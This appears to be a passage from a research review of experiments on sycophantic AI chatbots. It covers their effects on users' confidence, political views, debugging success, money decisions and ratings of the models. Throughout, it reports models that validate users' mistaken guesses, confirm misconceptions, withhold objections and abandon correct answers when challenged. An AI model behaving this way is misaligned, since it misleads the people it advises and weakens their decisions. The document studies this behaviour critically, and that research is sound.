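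The evidence that the choice of examples changes confidence is considerably stronger than the evidence that it changes discovery. The planned test of whether confirming examples hide the truth compared discovery rates in the confirming version (8.4%) and the disconfirming version (14.1%), and that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The default model also did worse than the disconfirming version, but the difference was barely significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The gap between the default model and random sequences was much larger and is very unlikely to be chance, but Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison.

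A fifth group used GPT-5.1 with instructions to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so open flattery did no more harm than the default and perhaps less. This raises the question of whether the default model's failure was sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated guess as a request to verify it, or may continue the pattern already in the conversation.

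Drop-out was also uneven, with 16.1% of the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. If the people who left were the most baffled, the random group's success rate is too high, but it would still have been around a quarter even if all of them had failed. The puzzle may be the larger problem. Wason's task misleads people because the true rule is broader than their guess, so examples that fit the guess nearly always fit the rule. When a guess is broader than the true rule, testing examples that fit the guess soon turns up some that break the rule.

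### Conversations about politics

People hold political opinions more firmly than guesses about number sequences, which should make their certainty harder to move. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on such opinions with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, a second with one instructed to challenge them, and a third with one given no instructions. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

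The validating chatbot raised certainty by about 4 points and extremity by just under 3. These effects were small, though they came from a single brief conversation. Iyer reports that the challenging chatbot lowered both, with extremity falling 2.28 points relative to the control group.

Greater certainty about gun control is hard to call overconfidence, because there is no objective standard for how certain a person should be. The self-ratings are better evidence of overconfidence. After talking to a validating chatbot, participants placed themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A chatbot instructed to validate everyone provides no information about how intelligent any one person is, so nothing in the conversation justified the change. In Moore and Healy's terms, participants ranked themselves too high, which doesn't show that they were too sure of any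 particular answer.

Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. This is close to the false belief that causes the harm in the running example, and it is some of the best evidence for the second premise. People discounted the disagreement but not the agreement, although in the running example the disagreement is what remains informative.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, separated the facts a chatbot supplied from the validation it offered. When both chatbots supplied facts, the validating one left people with more extreme views than the challenging one did. When neither supplied facts, there was no such difference. The one-sided choice of facts, much like GPT-5.1's choice of number sequences, therefore changed people's minds, while the validation made the conversation enjoyable. A chatbot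 that praised its users and gave them the facts on both sides might please them without making them more certain, but the experiment did not test one.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its participants read AI search results about ranked-choice voting, a policy few of them knew much about. Results slanted for or against the policy strongly affected their attitudes, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller but significant effect.

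In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly found that people who discussed a personal quarrel with a sycophantic model came away more certain that they were in the right.

In a newer experiment by Naveed and Fain, however, sycophancy made no significant difference to how much participants' confidence rose. After they discussed policy with GPT-5.4-mini, their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the version that put accuracy first, the default and the two sycophantic versions. Spending a few minutes putting an opinion into words may be enough to make people surer of it, whatever response they get, but the experiment had no group without a chatbot to test this.

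The versions did seem to differ in how often they made people less sure. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the default. But it also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the most sycophantic version, which makes the pattern hard to explain simply. The overall difference between versions narrowly missed significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of tests they had run.

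The evidence is thinner for models as companies ship them than for models instructed to flatter. GPT-5.1 slightly raised users' confidence on a number puzzle. GPT-4o did not make users' political views significantly more extreme, though Rathje and colleagues had predicted it would. GPT-5.4-mini raised confidence no more than a version of itself that put accuracy first.

### When extra confidence is justified

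A defender of these models could say that people should be more confident after good advice. In the running example, agreement from the independent model raises the user's confidence from 60% to 86%, and all 26 points are justified. A rise in confidence alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

Average confidence is also a poor way to detect the problem. Suppose the user always believes the advice is independent and switches whenever the model disagrees. With the independent model, this user is 80% sure on average and right 80% of the time. With the model that copies half the time, they are 83% sure on average and right 70% of the time. Researchers who recorded only confidence would find a 3-point rise, which they could easily dismiss as noise, and would miss the 10-point drop in accuracy.

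A study needs questions with known answers to distinguish justified from unjustified confidence, and it must record people's answers and confidence both before and after the advice. It should then compare confidence with accuracy separately for cases where the model agreed and cases where it objected. In the running example, all the overconfidence occurs in cases where the model agreed. The study also needs a group advised by a model that never saw their answers, because only that group shows the effect of independent advice.

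The number puzzle comes closest to this because it has a right answer and the random sequences didn't depend on participants' guesses. The political experiments can't separate the two explanations for certainty, however large the sample, because a participant who became more certain after hearing three true facts may have been right to. Useful information can also outweigh the agreement that comes with it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that advice from a measurably sycophantic model moved people, on average, away from their initial leanings.

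### Calibration after working with AI

People are often overconfident even without AI, so a study of calibration also needs a group that works alone. When Jones and colleagues tried out their reasoning questions on 90 students, the students were 64% sure on average and right 47% of the time. The researchers had picked hard questions, on which Moore and Healy would expect people to overestimate themselves.

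Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test using AI. The AI raised scores by about 3 points, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a later discussion of the study, but participants overestimated their scores by about 4. They did so even though the researchers had promised extra pay for accurate estimates, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

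The task gives little reason to blame sycophancy for this. Someone who pastes a logic problem into a chatbot needn't state their own answer, so the chatbot may have nothing to agree with. Participants may simply have overestimated how good the AI was at these problems.

Results were more favorable in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), where novices with access to language models were more confident and scored higher than novices without it. Both groups were badly overconfident. But when people said they were 100% sure, those with the models scored about 45% on average and those without scored about 35%. The models raised confidence and improved calibration, as we would expect if their advice was good.

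Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, studied how people judge their own ability once the AI is gone. Their 704 participants practiced fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave full solutions only on request, and then took a test without it. Those who had practiced with the assistant were not significantly worse at predicting their test scores than those who had practiced alone, and participants tended to underestimate themselves. Fractions are easier than law school logic problems, which may explain why these participants underestimated themselves while people solving the logic problems overestimated themselves.

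These three studies show that working with AI leaves people overconfident on some tasks but not others. None of them compared a model that had seen the user's answer with one that had not, so they can't show how much of that overconfidence comes from agreement.

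## Joint decisions: whether information outweighs agreement

The loop's third premise is that people who consult a sycophantic model make worse decisions than they would have with independent advice. Overconfidence alone doesn't show that they decided badly, because people can be too sure of a correct answer.

### Scoring reliance

Most experiments on human-AI teams record a person's answer, show them the AI's answer, and then record their final decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier scoring scheme by Schemmer and colleagues, which covers cases where the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. If the AI is right, the person can rightly switch to its answer or wrongly keep their own. If the person is right, they can rightly keep their answer or wrongly switch.

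Two rates summarize the results: the share of correct objections that the user accepts and the share of wrong objections that they resist. An ideal user would score 100% on both. A user who always defers scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who never listens scores the reverse.

Researchers also ask whether the team beats its better member, since otherwise that member might as well decide alone. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On bonus questions, each team agreed on a guess, saw the answers of two AI systems and then gave a final answer. The first guesses were right 42.8% of the time and the final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two AI answers with hindsight would have scored only 77.6%. Teams also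 got better at choosing between AI systems that disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end.

Other teams do worse than the AI alone. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 95 people judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, using labels from GPT-4 that were right 80% of the time. People scored about 70% alone and between 70% and 77% with the AI, depending on their background and how much the AI explained. The trivia teams may have done better partly because the question writers targeted different weaknesses in people and AI, so each could fill gaps in the other's knowledge.

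### What the scores miss

The scoring scheme has a blind spot, as von Felten and colleagues acknowledge: it can't measure reliance when the person and the AI agree from the start, which happens more often with a sycophantic model. Suppose the user in the running example accepts three-quarters of the model's right objections and resists five-sixths of the wrong ones. Out of 100 questions:

| | Independent model | Model that copies half the time |
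|---|---|---|
| Right switches | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong refusals to switch | 8 | 4 |
| Right refusals to switch | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong switches | 2 | 1 |
| User and model agree from the start | 56 | 78 |
| Final answers that are right | 82 | 71 |

The two reliance rates are the same in both columns, so researchers who reported only those rates would conclude that copying had done no harm. Yet the user gets 11 fewer answers right, because the copying model makes only half as many objections. For any copying rate *c*,

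final right answers = 60 + (1 − *c*) × (right switches − wrong switches),

where the switches are those the user would make with the independent model, here 24 and 2. Copying therefore removes a fixed share of whatever the user would have gained from the advice.

Sycophancy helps only users who would make worse decisions by following the model's own judgment, such as an expert who is right more often than the model but always defers to it.

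Comparing the team with its better member can also mislead unless the model's accuracy is measured without the user's answer in the prompt. The user in the table gets 71 answers right with the copying model, whose advice is right 70% of the time, so the team appears to beat both members. The same model would get 80 right if it never saw the user's answers.

Experiments that skip the person's first answer have a related problem. Chen and colleagues counted a mistake as over-reliance whenever the AI had made the same mistake. Among participants who saw only the AI's label, tutors made the same mistake as the AI on 66% of the questions it got wrong, and the others did so on 76%. But people working without the AI got 52% to 54% of those questions wrong, so most of the apparent over-reliance was error that people would probably have made without the AI.

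### Confident users and objections

Confident people dismiss more objections, and an objection doesn't help someone who dismisses it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence before seeing the AI's recommendation was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting it when it conflicted with the person's own view. If someone had an even chance of switching, a person one point more confident would switch 37% of the time, and someone two points more confident 25% of the time. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

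Rejecting advice is reasonable if the user's confidence is justified. Since the model in the running example is right 80% of the time, a user should overrule it only when more than 80% sure. A user who is right 60% of the time but feels 90% sure of every answer will still feel 69% sure after an objection, so they will never switch. They finish with 60 right answers whatever the copying rate.

Overconfidence this extreme harms the user a great deal, but sycophancy then does no further harm, because the user would have ignored the objections the model withheld. In a single decision, sycophancy does the most harm to people who would have listened. An overconfident user who still accepts some objections can be harmed by both.

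Experience may make people more dismissive of AI without making them more accurate. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the 47 trained tutors did no better alone than the 48 participants without that training, but they overrode the AI's correct labels more often and scored lower overall.

Agreement from one advisor can also lead people to disregard another. Gor and colleagues looked at cases where a trivia team guessed wrong, one AI system gave the same wrong answer and the other gave the right one. The teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but keeping the guess may have been reasonable, since two of the three answers matched. The figure also leaves out cases where the majority was right. But if the agreeing system had merely copied the team's guess, its answer would have been no evidence for that guess, and the team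 would probably not have known it was copied.

People become less confident when their advisors disagree. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people predicted incomes with advice from three AI systems. Their average confidence rose from 3.90 to 4.41 when the systems were unanimous and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 when the systems disagreed.

Disagreement from a single AI advisor may barely affect a user's confidence even when it changes the user's decision. Participants in *What's the Difference?* (2026) diagnosed themselves with an AI's help. The AI's agreement raised their confidence by 0.96 scale points and its disagreement lowered it by only 0.09, although they often changed their diagnosis after the AI contradicted them. The paper treats this asymmetry as confirmation bias.

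Even unbiased participants would show some asymmetry if they were rating whichever diagnosis they ended up with. In the running example, a user who starts at 60% should be 86% sure after the independent model agrees. If it disagrees and they switch, they should be 73% sure of the new answer. Their confidence should rise in both cases, but by twice as much after agreement.

Explanations can make advice more persuasive without making decisions better. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, written reasons led people to follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, with no significant gain in accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that participants became more accurate after seeing the AI's prediction, but that adding an explanation increased only their confidence.

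### Debugging with a sycophantic chatbot

The clearest evidence that sycophancy can ruin a joint decision comes from *Invisible Saboteurs*, in which Bo and colleagues watched 24 undergraduates debug two machine-learning programs. Each program contained four planted mistakes, such as failing to shuffle the data before splitting it. The students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a more sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1.

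Students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, and the researchers encouraged them to raise these ideas with the chatbot. A separate model, which had the solutions, looked for misconceptions in each message and passed them on to the chatbot. GPT-4.1 tended to correct these misconceptions without being asked. The more sycophantic version had instructions to validate them.

The researchers measured each repaired program by its F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement that fixing all the mistakes would have brought, compared with 5% with the more sycophantic one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. The difference between the chatbots was significant (p = 0.003), even though results varied widely among students.

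Students voiced misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both to a similar degree, but the advice they relied on differed. Unhelpful over-reliance made up 47.4% of interactions with the more sycophantic chatbot and 3% of those with the other. One student received code for an irrelevant fix, spent several turns trying to make it run and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

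Bo and colleagues could count such cases because they knew the planted mistakes and could see every change to the code. They could tell when a student acted on an error that the chatbot had confirmed, but not what the student would have done alone.

Before and after using each chatbot, students also rated 12 statements about the program from certainly false to certainly true. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots. But the less sycophantic one made students more certain of their correct beliefs and less certain of their false ones, while the other had no significant effect on either. Frequent users of AI were less affected by the sycophancy.

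Only seven of the 24 students noticed the sycophancy. Some of the others blamed themselves, assuming the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because they had asked poor questions. On average, students thought the less sycophantic chatbot had offered more alternative ideas and led to a better program, but they didn't find it significantly more helpful or enjoyable.

Correction did not always work. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly told one student that the program was overfitting, which means learning quirks of its training data that don't carry over to new cases. The student ignored the suggested fix, kept doubting the diagnosis and rated the chatbot unreliable because of it.

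Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their design probably exaggerates the effect. The less sycophantic chatbot had help from a model that knew the solutions, so it corrected errors better than an ordinary chatbot would. Some students would not normally have opened with their own theory. No group worked without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the sycophantic one was worse than having none.

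### Thirty decisions with GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o

Conlon and Schwardmann included decisions made without AI. In March 2026, they gave each of 1,510 American adults ten decisions from a set of 30, most of them with real money at stake. For example, participants divided money with a stranger, split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, or estimated a tax bill.

For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. In about a third of cases, they then made their final choice without a chat. In the rest, they first talked to GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o for up to four minutes, starting with a suggested message that stated their leaning. Half of these roughly 10,000 chats used a baseline prompt designed to resemble ordinary ChatGPT. The other half used the same prompt with an added instruction to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

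The baseline models were already sycophantic. They were 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it supported the participant's leaning than when it opposed it, and 62% of the considerations they raised supported that leaning. The added instruction increased these figures to 59 points and 77%.

To measure the effect on decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. A wider gap between the two groups would mean the chats had polarized them. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. A baseline chat narrowed it by 0.22, or about a fifth, with both groups moving toward the middle.

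The table gives the main effects in standard deviations, each compared with making the decision without a chat.

| | Baseline chat | More sycophantic chat |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Size of errors, where there is a right answer | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Certainty, where there is a right answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty, other decisions | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Gap between the groups' confidence in a direction | −0.05 | +0.12 |

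Added sycophancy nearly eliminated the narrowing, but it did not push the groups further apart than they were without a chat. The remaining effect of −0.03 could easily be due to chance. Sycophancy therefore affected participants, but the information in the baseline chats seems to have outweighed it.

One transcript shows how an agreeable model can still change a decision. A participant was leaning toward taking on many paid counting jobs. The baseline model's reply included both the benefit that this could boost their earnings and a warning that repetitive work often feels longer than expected. The model then calculated that 20 jobs would pay $5 for 20 to 40 minutes of counting, and the participant settled on 10. In a more sycophantic chat, a participant leaning toward fewer jobs was told only that this was sensible, and took on four jobs.

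People can move away from their first leaning without deciding better. On a question with two options, a person can only stay or switch, so even random advice would bring the groups closer together, as would the copying model in the running example. Three of the 30 tasks had only two options. When Conlon and Schwardmann used participants' certainty instead of their choices on those three, the overall narrowing fell from 0.21 to 0.13 in comparable analyses. It remained significant, but these three tasks account for about a third of the headline figure.

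The accuracy results are better evidence that people learned something. On the seven tasks with right answers, a baseline chat reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. A chat with added sycophancy reduced them by 0.04 in the analysis shown in the table and by 0.10 in a simpler one. The difference between the two kinds of chat was not clearly significant in either analysis (p = 0.09 and p = 0.54). This comparison is the closest the experiment comes to testing whether sycophancy makes decisions less accurate, and it provides only weak evidence that it does.

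The evidence that added sycophancy inflates confidence is stronger. After baseline chats, people were more certain and more accurate, so at least some of their extra certainty may have been justified. More sycophantic chats raised certainty further on questions without a right answer and made people more confident in the direction they first leaned, but did not make their choices more extreme. On tasks with right answers, the extra gain in certainty was too small to distinguish from chance.

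Baseline GPT-5.2 narrowed the gap somewhat more than baseline GPT-4o, though the difference was not consistently significant. When instructed to be sycophantic, GPT-4o still narrowed the gap by about 0.1, but GPT-5.2 no longer narrowed it. GPT-5.2, the newer model, may have followed the instruction more effectively.

Most experts did not predict these results. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 experts, mostly from the social and computer sciences, to predict the effect of a ChatGPT-like model. Most (84.7%) expected it to be sycophantic, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic model would polarize choices. Only six expected both that the model would bring choices closer together and that sycophancy would weaken this effect.

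AI advice does not always change decisions, however. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared people who received AI advice, human advice or no advice. Neither kind of advice changed what people did when money was at stake, and their confidence did not differ significantly.

### Compared with what?

The debugging experiment and the 30 decisions seem to contradict each other because they use different comparisons. The user in the table of switches gets 60 answers right alone, 71 with a model that copies half the time and 82 with an independent one. Researchers would conclude that a sycophantic model improves decisions if they compared 71 with 60, and that sycophancy makes decisions worse if they compared 71 with 82.

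Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison with no AI helps someone decide whether to consult today's models. The third premise is about how a company's model should behave, so Bo and colleagues' comparison with a better chatbot is more relevant to it. Neither experiment tested the premise directly. A direct test would need a group advised by the same model when it had not been given their first answer.

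Conlon and Schwardmann's results allow a rough guess at the effect in such a group. Their added instruction raised the share of supporting considerations by 15 percentage points and weakened the narrowing by 0.18 standard deviations. If the relationship is linear, a model that gave equal time to both sides would have narrowed the gap by about 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for the baseline. Ordinary sycophancy would then have reduced the narrowing by about 40%. The linear relationship is a guess, and more narrowing would not necessarily mean better decisions.

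The tasks also differed in how much opportunity sycophancy had to do harm. Bo and colleagues' students wrote down specific misconceptions and then spent up to 15 minutes acting on them, so a single bad confirmation could waste most of a session. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants mostly sent the suggested opening message unchanged, and that message stated a leaning without defending it. Their chats lasted about three minutes, and the models' replies were usually about two sentences. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that sycophancy may do more harm when a decision involves people's identity or ego.

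Sycophantic advice is worse than none only if agreement stops people from doing something useful that they would otherwise have done. Suppose the user in the running example looks up every answer when working alone, catches half of their mistakes and finishes with 80 right. If they instead stop looking things up, accept the model's agreement as confirmation and follow all its objections, they still get 80 right with the independent model, but only 70 with the model that copies half the time.

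Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was poorly suited to detect this kind of loss. Its tasks were short and self-contained, so people deciding without a chat had little reason to consult anyone else. Someone deciding whether to leave a job or reopen a lawsuit can often ask a friend or a lawyer, but a model's agreement may persuade them not to.

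## Approval: whether users reward agreement

The loop's fourth premise, that users trust an agreeing model and reward it, links one person's conversation to the model everyone uses.

Researchers often treat several kinds of approval as one. A user may trust the model, feel satisfied with a conversation, say they would come back, or choose the model again when the choice has consequences. Companies can observe ratings and repeat visits but not trust, so trust matters mostly within the conversation, where it affects how much weight the user gives the next reply.

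Users can also trust an AI model that they consider sycophantic. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person. They judged the chatbots both more sycophantic and more trustworthy than the human advisors.

The running example suggests that approval depends on how often users learn the right answer. If users give a thumbs-up whenever the model agrees with them, the independent model gets 56 thumbs-ups per 100 questions, and the model that copies the user's answer half the time gets 78. If users instead learn every right answer and reward accurate advice, the independent model gets 80 and the copying model 70.

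Real users probably fall somewhere in between. If they learn the right answer on a share *f* of questions and reward agreement on the rest, then for any copying rate *c*,

thumbs-up per 100 questions = *f* × (80 − 20*c*) + (1 − *f*) × (56 + 44*c*).

Copying gets more approval as long as *f* is below 44/64, or about 69%. A programmer might learn the answer that often, because code either runs or doesn't, but someone asking about a personal quarrel rarely will.

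### What the 49% means

The best-known study of approval, which Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026, is about such quarrels. They first compared people with 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all tested between March and August 2025. The most quoted finding is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans".

On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do in 39% of the answers that took a clear side. The models did so in 87% on average, a gap of 48 percentage points. They endorsed the asker more than twice as often as people did.

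The 49 appears to be an average of three results, of which only the 48-point gap is a real comparison with people. In the second, the models sided with the author in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. The human figure is zero because the researchers picked posts whose authors the Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. In the third, the models endorsed 47% of a set of harmful, dishonest or irresponsible actions, for which the study gives no human rate.

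These percentages leave out the answers that took no clear side, which were most of the answers to the requests for advice. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues gives counts that include them. By those counts, the models explicitly endorsed the asker about 25% of the time and disapproved about 3% of the time, while people endorsed the asker 12% of the time and disapproved 19% of the time. The models therefore differed from people at least as much in how rarely they disapproved as in how often they endorsed. The human answers came from advice columns and highly rated Reddit comments, whose writers may be blunter than a friend would be.

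### Support and condemnation after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from Reddit, such as one in which a man shares news of his wife's pregnancy three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Reddit users had judged the poster wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either supported or faulted the poster. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds.

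The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored after support than after criticism, on scales that run up to 7. The first column covers the 804 people in one of the two experiments with imagined disputes.

| | Imagined dispute | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.42 | +0.46 |
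| Trust in the AI's capability | +0.27 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.29 | +0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.54 | +0.61 |

Repairing the conflict meant apologizing, trying to make things better or changing something about oneself. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support.

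The other experiment with imagined disputes, which had 801 participants, produced similar results. The researchers also labeled the reply as written by either an AI or a person. Participants trusted the same words more when they thought a person had written them, but the label did not significantly affect how much a supportive reply changed their judgment. A supportive reply can therefore sway users who don't especially trust its source.

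These results support the fourth premise for three kinds of approval (satisfaction, trust and a stated wish to return), but only for a choice between extremes. The conversations about real quarrels compared a version of GPT-4o told to treat the user's actions as justified with one told to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have liked the support, disliked the condemnation, or both.

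The critical chatbot may also have deserved some of its low ratings. The researchers chose quarrels in which a reasonable person could take either side, so a chatbot that always condemned the user was presumably sometimes unfair. The imagined disputes are better evidence that users reward agreement, because there the critical reply matched the human consensus and participants still rated it lower.

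The study has no neutral version for comparison because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often interpreted neutral replies as approval. If so, a model might get some of the reward for agreement just by not objecting, which would be consistent with how rarely the 11 models disapproved.

### Less agreement or a colder tone?

In November 2026, Naveed and Fain compared GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions to three other versions: one that put accuracy and independent judgment first, one that was mildly sycophantic, and one that was strongly sycophantic. An ordinary model is a more useful comparison than one that condemns its users. In the first of two studies, 200 people discussed social media moderation, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics.

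The researchers also tested how well each version stuck to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The first row of the table shows results from that test, and the other rows show results from the discussions.

| | Accuracy first | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
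| Discussions in which users changed their opinion rating | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Average number of exchanges | 3.57 | 3.38 | 3.41 | 3.28 |

Users rated the most accurate version worst. On five-point scales, it scored 0.78 points below the default on respect, 0.64 on satisfaction and 0.52 on trust. It also scored below both sycophantic versions on respect and satisfaction. Its users were the most likely to become less sure of their opinions, which may partly explain the low ratings. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the default on any of these ratings, and the more sycophantic one was far less accurate under pressure.

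Participants were discussing policy questions without a right answer, so they couldn't have known about that inaccuracy. Their ratings favored a version that is more likely to abandon correct answers, but this doesn't mean that people knowingly prefer wrong advice.

The low ratings did not come with shorter conversations. The number of exchanges didn't differ significantly between versions, and it was slightly higher for the accuracy-first version than for the others. A company that measured only conversation length would have found no disadvantage to accuracy. But participants were completing a paid task, so they were less free to leave than ordinary users.

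In the second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. On average, people added about 15 words after feedback from the accuracy-first version and 7 after feedback from the mildly sycophantic one. An AI grader's scores showed no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. For a simple email, independent feedback may bring little benefit to offset the approval it loses.

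Naveed and Fain told the accuracy-first version to stay respectful, but they did not vary tone and agreement separately. Participants may have disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. The difference matters for the loop because making the model friendlier would let a company offer more independent advice without losing approval only if the problem was tone.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated praise from agreement. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o, which either praised them or kept a neutral tone, and either came around to their opinion or continued to present both sides. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

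| | Comes around to the user's view | Presents both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem more authentic when its tone was neutral, and less authentic when it also praised the user. Sun and Wang suggest that agreement or praise alone seems sincere, but the two together make people suspect a motive. Twenty-six participants who used the chatbot that did both expressed skepticism about it, and one compared it to a "yes man". One man whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone thought it did so because he was "making good points".

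Participants who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again, so flattery can lower trust by making the chatbot seem less authentic. But praise also made the chatbot feel more like a social presence, and agreement made people less irritated. Both of these effects went with higher trust. Flattery can therefore raise or lower trust, depending on which effects are stronger. The effect on authenticity was small, and the links to trust are correlations, so people who already trusted a chatbot may have been readier to call it authentic.

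Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of their experiments with imagined disputes, which also varied the style of the reply. Supportive replies raised trust in the AI's integrity by 0.61 points when the style was neutral, but the study's estimates imply that this gain almost disappeared when the reply sounded like a close friend. Style did not change how strongly the reply convinced participants that they were in the right.

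Both experiments suggest that obvious flattery is easier to resist than subtler sycophancy. A model that drops its objections in a professional tone may keep more of the user's trust, and a user who trusts it has little reason to penalize it. Complaints can't be used to measure how common this is, because only people who notice the sycophancy complain about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' discussions of ChatGPT, found that about 1.3% of them described sycophancy as a problem for trust. Other users welcomed the validation.

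The experiment on self-driving cars also offers some hope that users will accept a friendly chatbot that doesn't simply agree with them. Participants found the version that praised them and presented both sides about as authentic as the one that agreed in a neutral tone. Some said they liked having their view acknowledged before hearing others. However, Sun and Wang did not test a friendly chatbot that told people they were wrong, which is harder to accept than hearing both sides of a debate.

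### When people choose

People give up nothing by rating a chatbot highly, and they may do so without wanting to use it again. Whether they choose to use it again is closer to what a company sees when users stay or leave.

In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to. The sycophantic system got 54.6% of the votes, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

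Conlon and Schwardmann, whose study of 30 decisions provided the main evidence that information can outweigh agreement, found no such preference. After each chat, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. They knew that chatbots could differ in style but not how. For a randomly chosen 1% of participants, one of these answers determined which chatbot they got.

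People chose the same chatbot again 65% of the time. Those who had talked to the more sycophantic version did so 1.5 percentage points less often than those who had talked to the baseline. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −3 points to almost exactly zero, so a meaningful preference for extra sycophancy is unlikely. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable.

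A company trying to win over these participants would have gained far more from a better model than from a more flattering one. Participants were 5 to 6 points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o, and they rated it 0.18 points more useful.

The incentive discouraged careless answers, but the stakes were still low. Each participant's answer had only a small chance of counting, and it would then affect a single chat of a few minutes. The choice mattered much less than deciding which chatbot to pay for each month.

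Participants in the two experiments also chose for different purposes. Someone choosing a partner for more conversation may value feeling understood, while someone estimating a tax bill wants a good estimate. Rathje and colleagues likewise found that validation made political conversations enjoyable. Users may therefore reward agreement more when they are talking partly for the sake of the conversation, and these are also the conversations where a right answer is hardest to find.

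Preferring an agreeable advisor can also be sensible. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants read advice from several AI advisors, then chose among them for new tasks, including some where the AI would act on their behalf. They shifted toward advisors whose recommendations had matched their own values. Anyone who delegates a decision has good reason to want the delegate to share their values. Such an advisor is sycophantic only if it would have recommended something else to a user who leaned the other way.

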